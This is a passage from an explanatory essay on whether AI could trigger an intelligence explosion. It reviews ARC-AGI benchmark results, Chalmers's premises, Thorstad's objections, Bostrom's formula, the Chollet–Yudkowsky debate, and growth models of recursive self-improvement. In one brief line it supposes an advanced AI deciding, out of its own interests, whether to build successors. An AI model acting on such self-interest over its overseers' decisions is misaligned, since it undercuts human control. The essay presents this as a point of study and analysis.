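Chollet and colleagues then released ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles that combine several rules. They tested about 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. On the average puzzle, 75% of human attempts succeeded. In May 2025, o3 scored 3%, and the designers treat anything below 5% as noise. ARC Prize's table of scores, *Results*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. Machines went from no measurable ability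 to well above the average tester in about 13 months.

Practice may explain part of this. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* says its designers believe that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that the number 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC puzzles use this code, but nobody had told the model about it or mentioned ARC. The model was clearly familiar with this type of puzzle, even though the private puzzles themselves were new to it.

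### Games without instructions

For the third test, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation built small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice what happens, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to do it. The designers made the private games differ from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

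If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. Matching the baseline scores 100%, taking twice as many actions scores 25%, and taking three times as many scores 11%. Squaring makes late progress look abrupt, since a model that goes from twice the baseline to matching it jumps from 25% to 100%. But squaring doesn't explain the scores near zero, because the test stops a model that takes five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes scores about 4% or more. A model with a total below 1% must have failed to complete most levels.

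All the leading models were in that position when the test came out in March 2026. They then improved faster than almost anyone expected.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

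In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called the July score of 7.8% "scandalously" bad and good at once. Alberto noted that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, but they did so in less than two months.

In the standard setup, the model loses its reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one measures a model with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember their plan from one action to the next. But the standard result is still useful, because a very capable player should be able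 to write itself adequate notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra still can't always do so. The blogger thezvi quotes ARC Prize's figures for both setups in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Memory settings also affect how models compare with people. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that similar memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. That average is consistent with the claim that humans can solve the whole test, which means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. If OpenAI's estimate is right, its models went from somewhat below the average tester to far above in about two months.

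That is very fast, and much closer to the crossing people read into Yudkowsky's picture than anything in the history of chess. But the chess programs went from the level of an ordinary player to that of the world champion, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that members of the public can finish in about 20 minutes. Its score stops at 100%, so it can't show how a model compares with the best people. The timing also depends partly on the designers, who choose tasks that current models fail and measure the time from publication, when models may already have most of the abilities they need.

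### What a perfect score means

The results count against the view that models only use knowledge to make up for poor learning. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Instead, once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. GPT-6 Astra kept its notes in a kind of algebra that it made up as it played, recording where each object was and which moves had to come next.

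Outsiders can't tell how many similar games a developer used in training, so some of this skill may again come from practice. Human testers have had no practice, at least in games of this type. The model also costs more than people, though it uses fewer actions. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run cost about $4,100, while paying people to attempt the same 55 games once would cost about $700 at ARC Prize's rates, before bonuses.

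A high score on one test does not reliably predict a high score even on the next test in the same series. In ARC Prize's table, the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly above the average for human attempts, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. The model's memory settings may explain part of the gap.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the first artificial general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the model a major milestone but declined to go that far, because the games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people do.

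Users of GPT-6.2 Astra encountered this difference. Several praised its mathematics, but thezvi reports that most feedback was negative, and that the model solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. The same model had worked out the unstated goal of every game in the test. In a game, though, the player learns when a level is complete, while a person with a vague request may not know what would satisfy them until they see it.

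## Why would smarter machines produce still smarter ones?

For an intelligence explosion to happen, machines must surpass people, and each generation of machines must then build a better one. Good treated the second step as nearly obvious. Chalmers turned it into an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### The three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

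1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", so if all three are true, AI++ will arrive before too long unless a defeater prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, periods Chalmers chose to be cautious.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People might not want to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers considered motives the most likely obstacle, though not an obvious one. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether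 the US government would try to prevent AI+, they agreed that it wouldn't, because if it did, a foreign power might build AI+ first.

The main support for the first premise is brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The argument is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. This only has to show that one route to AI exists, so the argument works even if people build AI another way. Chalmers also argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do it faster. In a later reply to critics he gave this argument a secondary role, partly because Bostrom and Carl Shulman had objected that evolution may have produced intelligence only through extraordinary luck. We would still find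 ourselves on a planet where it happened, because planets without intelligent life have no one to observe them.

The second premise depends on an extendible method of creating intelligence, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce smarter children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a much better candidate. Developers have made language models more capable for years by improving the learning algorithms and training for longer. The method only has to extend a little past the human level, so the premise could hold even if progress stalled later. Someone who rejects the premise has to believe that machines can match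 us but that progress then stops almost exactly there, which would be a strange coincidence.

### Gains that continue and gains that run out

The third premise is Good's step. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, whether human or machine. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ. Suppose that whenever one designer is δ more intelligent than another, it can build a system δ more intelligent than anything the other could build. Then AI₁ can build AI₂, which is δ more intelligent than AI₁, AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on until the steps add up to AI++.

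Under what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. He suggests treating δ as a ratio, such as 10%, and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The thesis has to be true of only one type of system, not every possible mind, and only for enough steps to reach AI++.

The table sets the intelligence of a human-level designer at 1 and gives the intelligence of its successors. The first two patterns of gains are Chalmers's examples. In the third, each gain is 98% of the one before, so the sequence begins 10%, 9.8%, 9.6%.

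| Rounds of improvement | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is 98% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 2.40 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 67.9 |
| Limit | none | 1.21 | about 130 |

If machines gain 10% in intelligence every round, they pass 100 times human intelligence in the 49th. If the gains instead halve each round, from 10% to 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, they add up to 20%, which compounding raises to a little over 21%. Each machine still builds a better one, but there is no explosion because their intelligence never rises beyond that limit.

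Returns diminish in the last column too, yet the machines pass 100 in the 144th round before levelling off. So a critic has to argue that returns will diminish quickly, not just that they will diminish.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases can approach a limit, as the halving gains do. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the sequence is at least δ better than the last. This answers the logical objection, but McDermott can still deny that such a sequence of machines will exist. Chalmers accepts that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

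One parody of Good's argument starts from a point made by a teacher in the audience at Berkeley, that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could therefore train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects such an explosion. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can do with them. Good's argument has the same form, so anyone defending it has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in the ways that matter. One clear difference is that a designer, unlike a teacher, can replace the brain.

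Chalmers also restated the argument without assuming a single scale of intelligence. This version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers build still better ones. It also requires that improving this ability improves others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If only the first requirement held, machines could become far better at programming but no better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to be a complete barrier, because a brilliant designer that isn't good at medicine could still build something that is.

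### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Fast growth often stops early. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

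One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that better researchers can't abolish this effect, because it comes from the problem itself, and any sensible researcher, human or artificial, makes the easy discoveries first.

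Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. For AI, the slow part might be building chip factories or generating electricity.

Defenders have a good answer to the point that ideas get harder to find, because machines could also increase the supply of researchers. Human research teams grow slowly, but a company that halves the computation its AI researchers need can run twice as many on the same chips. If each halving takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers would finish it in three-quarters of the time the last one took, provided they didn't get in each other's way. If it takes three times as much work, they would need 1.5 times as long. Ord describes economic models of this kind, in which explosive growth is still possible even though ideas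 get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders already build declining research productivity into their models. So the drug and chip figures show that research gets harder, but not that it gets hard enough to stop the process.

Thorstad is more persuasive about the evidence Chalmers offered for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that even small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single comparison from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. One such comparison can't show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of improvement.

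The example also confuses design ability with intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. If so, greater general intelligence doesn't always bring a greater ability to design intelligent machines, which is one way the thesis could fail. Chalmers could talk only about design ability, as his restated argument allows. But then the example works only if Turing's machines were good designers themselves, and they designed nothing. Turing's achievements are also a reason to think that the gap in design ability between him and an average person was enormous rather than small.

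### Bostrom's version

Bostrom proposed a formula in *Superintelligence* for how fast a machine improves:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If a team supplies 10 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence takes 5, the system gains 2 points a month. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes a "crossover" after which most of the effort comes from the AI. From then on, every improvement also increases the effort available for the next one. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall as well, and concluded that the machine would probably become superintelligent within months or years at most, and perhaps within hours.

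Thorstad finds three of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but modest. Engineers could quickly tidy up the first brain emulation, give a system far more to read (Bostrom's example is the Library of Congress), and add hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that extra content and spare hardware are one-off gains, and that developers had probably used them up already. Developers in fact went on to get enormous gains from both, but those gains took years, and each required far more text and hardware than the one before. Bostrom's two other reasons are that there could be a single brilliant software insight, and that general reasoning could become good enough to improve itself. Thorstad thinks these restate the hope without supporting it.

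Bostrom also appealed to history. If a system's capacity has doubled every 18 months under constant effort, then a month's work achieves twice as much on a system that is twice as capable, so recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability. Once the system supplies its own effort, doubling its intelligence doubles the effort and halves the recalcitrance, which makes progress four times as fast. On Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

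Thorstad gives two replies. First, the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold, so it wasn't constant. Second, growth in the number of transistors isn't the same as growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second reply. Between 1971 and 2014, a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip, and the number added each year, by about three million. Research effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 150,000-fold. Bostrom's formula requires counting transistors when capacity means the number of transistors. By that count, hardware gains became far less recalcitrant, and the formula still gives growth faster than exponential. Thorstad's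 claim that they became more recalcitrant is true only if you count doublings. The dispute is therefore about whether intelligence rises more like the number of transistors or more like the number of doublings.

### Points and odds

Thorstad's evidence that intelligence rises in proportion to the number of times computation doubles is a survey of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. In each, people used exponentially more computation over time, but performance rose only roughly linearly. If intelligence behaves in the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow much faster than exponentially.

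Ord replies that the straight line in chess comes from the choice of scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Leaving draws aside, and setting the strength of a player rated 1300 at 1, the conversion is:

strength = 10^((rating − 1300) ÷ 400)

A player rated 1700 therefore has a strength of 10. If chess programs had gained exactly their average of 38 points in every year of crossing the human range, their progress would look like this on the two scales:

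| Year | Elo rating | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1300 | 1 |
| 10 | 1680 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 2060 | 79 |
| 30 | 2440 | 708 |
| 40 | 2820 | 6,310 |

Both columns describe the same programs playing the same games. The rating grows linearly, by the same amount each year, while strength grows exponentially, by about 24% a year, doubling roughly every three years.

Thorstad invited defenders to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential increase, and playing strength is one. Improvement can also be exponential when scores have a maximum. If a system goes from answering 90% of questions correctly to 99% and then 99.9%, the last step adds less than one percentage point, but each step multiplies the average number of answers per mistake by ten.

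This considerably weakens Thorstad's survey but doesn't prove the proportionality thesis. Ord says it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential, and he doesn't claim that strength is the true measure of chess ability. He says the same is true of progress on overall measures of AI. This uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Chalmers noticed in 2010 that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He wanted to use only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but we can't tell by intuition whether a program that gains 400 points has become ten times better.

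Switching to a logarithm doesn't change whether growth has a ceiling. The gains that halve each time lead to a ceiling on either scale, and the steady gains of 10% don't on either. So if a critic can show that machines will soon run out of improvements, this kind of rescaling doesn't remove the objection, but it can remove one based only on some score rising in a straight line.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

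François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued against the whole idea in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its environment. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had nothing to read and few problems worthy of their talent. Chollet concluded that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output.

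Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but denied that it needs a lot. His example was a simple rule for predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads next time at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). It starts at one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. The rule contains no knowledge of any particular coin, but after a couple of hundred tosses it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. A machine might likewise need three days to learn to control an octopus's body, and Yudkowsky didn't see why that would matter. He also pointed out that chimpanzees depend on their environment as much as humans do, yet humans became much more capable.

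Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. The environment that matters for Chalmers's third premise is AI research, much of which takes place inside computers, where a machine can try something and see the result without waiting for a cell to grow. Chollet's remark that all the intelligent systems we know are highly specialised is also out of date. It was fair in 2017, when the best AI systems played Go or sorted images, but the models that now master his puzzles can also do research calculations in physics.

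Chollet's other claim, that self-improving systems are common and don't explode, is harder to dismiss. Science is the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI, since its discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. Chollet had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. In the 2017 essay he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. His explanation, in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, is that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

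Chollet overstated his case when he said that no complex real-world system grows by a constant multiple at each step. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for a long time because people find ways round its many bottlenecks. But an economy that grows by a few per cent a year is no precedent for an explosion. Yudkowsky also broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear, which he blamed on human bureaucracies and on every new scientist having to start learning from nothing. He gave little evidence for the first explanation, and Thorstad's fishing pond analogy explains the same slowdown with better evidence. The second explanation is stronger, because a company can copy what a trained model knows.

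Even if Chollet is right about science, linear progress could be very fast. Suppose that the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and that each doubling brings one more unit of progress. If the number of AI researchers doubled every year, by the same rule they would deliver a unit every year. Progress would still be linear, but fifteen times as fast. That pace would last only while the researchers had enough computing power and could run their experiments quickly enough. Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, AI might progress only 50 times faster, because their computers wouldn't speed up with them.

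### What would count as evidence

The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on the proportionality thesis. Machines already surpass people at a growing list of tasks, and the methods behind them can clearly be extended, but neither fact shows whether a better designer of AI produces a successor that improves on it by the same amount.

The best evidence would come from timing equal steps of progress, such as each halving of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. A laboratory could keep its hardware and human staff fixed, let each new generation of models do the research, and record how long each halving took. If the halvings came faster and faster, the models' growing ability would be more than making up for the increasing difficulty of the research. If they slowed down, the models' ability would not be growing enough to keep up, even if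 they did well on other tests. Measuring time also avoids most of the trouble with Elo ratings, because the units of time are fixed.

One quick halving wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that Turing's computer wasn't. The pattern would have to hold over several generations, and abilities other than AI research would have to improve too. The rapid progress of recent years doesn't settle the question by itself, because companies have kept adding chips and researchers. A model may have taken less time to arrive than its predecessor because it had a bigger budget.

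## Would the growth be sudden?

If machines do build better machines, their progress could speed up, hold steady or slow down. Economists use one simple equation to tell these cases apart, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. Let A measure how good AI systems are, for example by how many automated researchers a fixed set of chips can run. The equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

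The left side is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r controls how much the speed depends on A's current level. With r = 0, the speed is constant and A rises in a straight line. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last by a constant factor, so A reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a mathematical singularity.

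For any r other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r−1))

where A₀ is the starting level. Take A₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year. With r = 1.2, the formula becomes (1 − 0.2t)^(−5). The bracket shrinks to zero after 5 years, which sends A to infinity. With r = 0.7, it becomes (1 + 0.3t)^(10/3), which grows forever but is finite at every date.

| Year | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
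| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 14 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 21 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1.2, most of the growth comes at the very end. A is 3,125 after four years and about 780 million after four years and eleven months. But after one year the three columns are still close together, so people would struggle to tell which one matched the growth they were seeing.

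A singularity can also be a long way off. With r = 1.02 and everything else the same, it comes after 50 years. After five years, A would be 194, compared with 117 if r were 0.98, in which case there would never be a singularity.

### Where r comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast research produces new ideas. In the form that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

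Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. λ measures how well their efforts add up. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, which is Thorstad's fishing-pond effect. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls.

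With automated researchers, better software increases L. Suppose AI does all the research, C is the available compute, and A is now the efficiency of the software, so that L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the standard equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore explodes when λ is greater than β, that is, when the benefit of more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

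Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. In principle, a company could end up with billions of automated researchers no more intelligent than the first. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β, the return to research. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done, and growth explodes if it is above 1. (Some papers call this ratio r, though it is not the r in the equations above.)

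In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every four and a half months. If AI took over all the research starting from that pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. This would be sudden enough to meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, which is years of advances compressed into months or less. By the same arithmetic, A would reach infinity about two months later, so the pattern can't last.

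An average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, whereas Jones's model assumes that researchers get in each other's way. If λ and β were both half as large, the return to research would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. The return is also uncertain, since the 90% ranges for two of the three subfields include values below 1. And the data come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, which may have made the software research look more productive than it was.

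Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, how much research a chip can do on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

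Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. Both returns passed the threshold in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe the past. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

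People still do part of the research, so a slightly different condition applies today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines a model's scores on many tests. They roughly estimate that each point gained since early 2025 has raised productivity by 9%, but this relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI makes them four times as productive, which is probably too high. They expect the figure to rise because recent model improvements have added more to research than earlier ones did.

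### Improvement comes in rounds

An AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research, so improvement comes in rounds. The standard equation assumes instead that every improvement feeds back at once, an assumption Ord corrected in August 2026. The howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are usually too short to hear, so a smooth equation describes the growth well enough, but for AI they could last months or years.

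Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the amount by which A rises in that round. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

ΣTₙ < ∞ and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

where Σ means the total over all rounds. In words, the rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the gains must add up to more than any limit.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite total. If the gains add up to a finite number, A stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. If the generation times add up to a finite time T and the gains add up to infinity, A passes every level within time T of the start.

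Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages. It is hard to meet. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. But if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total time is finite, and A reaches infinity even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

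A singularity therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on increasing the gains. Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every round takes three months, and A doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and rises sixteenfold in the third. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but A is still finite at every date because there are only four rounds a year.

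Growth like this is faster than any exponential, yet it never reaches a singularity. It can't happen in the standard equation, where any r above 1 leads to a singularity, but Ord considers it the normal case when improvement comes in rounds. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that a singularity was coming. No measurement over a limited period could show that, because the theorem depends on all the rounds still to come.

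### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who devised the theory of ideal prediction, described an intelligence explosion that does meet the Zeno condition. As in Yudkowsky's early example of AI programs that speed up their own computers, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so growth becomes infinite after four years.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, … months. Computers are 32 times as fast at year 4, when they would have been infinitely fast without this limit, and 512 times as fast at year 5. From then on their speed rises sixteenfold every year, which is fast but ordinary exponential growth.

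| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 |

The minimum matters far more in the long run than at first. With a minimum of one month instead of six, computers would be 4 times as fast at year 4 and about 4,000 times as fast at year 5.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement take only seconds, such as when a model rewrites its instructions and tools, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

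A wait of three months is realistic for now, since Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take that long or longer. Companies could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much either method would shorten it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches much the same limit with a different model, which borrows the reproduction number, R, from the study of epidemics. The effect of each small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. When a cycle takes a fixed time τ, the effect's growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however much research a company does. For example, if R is 2 and each cycle takes three months, the effect can at most double every three months.

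In Burtsev's simplest version, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. So rapid progress doesn't prove that AI is improving itself, and a self-reinforcing process might at first be too slow to notice. It could also develop across several companies without occurring inside any of them. If two companies each have an R of 0.7, neither's progress will be self-reinforcing on its own. But if each also contributes 0.4 to the other, through published research or shared tools, their combined R is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

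### Ord's phases

Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases if each generation takes some minimum time and raises A by a constant percentage. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once AI does all the research and the generations can't get any shorter, A grows exponentially again, but much faster. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

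The sudden part is the second phase, when the growth rate is rising. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum, this phase lasts about three and a half years. Ord doesn't estimate how long it would last in reality, and adds that progress could be dangerously fast without it. If AI only made research ten times faster, the curve would keep its shape, but every year would bring a decade of progress.

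The rise might also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Some of that work has limited room for improvement. If a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, no one can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Progress could be explosive while such gains last, and then stall until AI becomes good at something else.

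### Can researchers replace experiments?

In the models so far, extra researchers are useful even if they have no extra chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, drop this assumption. They replace L in Jones's equation with a combination of research labour and research compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much research gets done as labour increases and compute stays at 1, with equal weight on each.

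| Research labour | Research done if σ = 2 | Research done if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

If σ is 2, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them carefully or running smaller ones. If σ is 0.5, extra labour can at most double the research, because the researchers end up waiting for chips.

The condition for an explosion now depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must still be greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ must exceed β by a margin that depends on how much compute matters. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

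The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace staff with compute, they should have bought a lot more compute per employee. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

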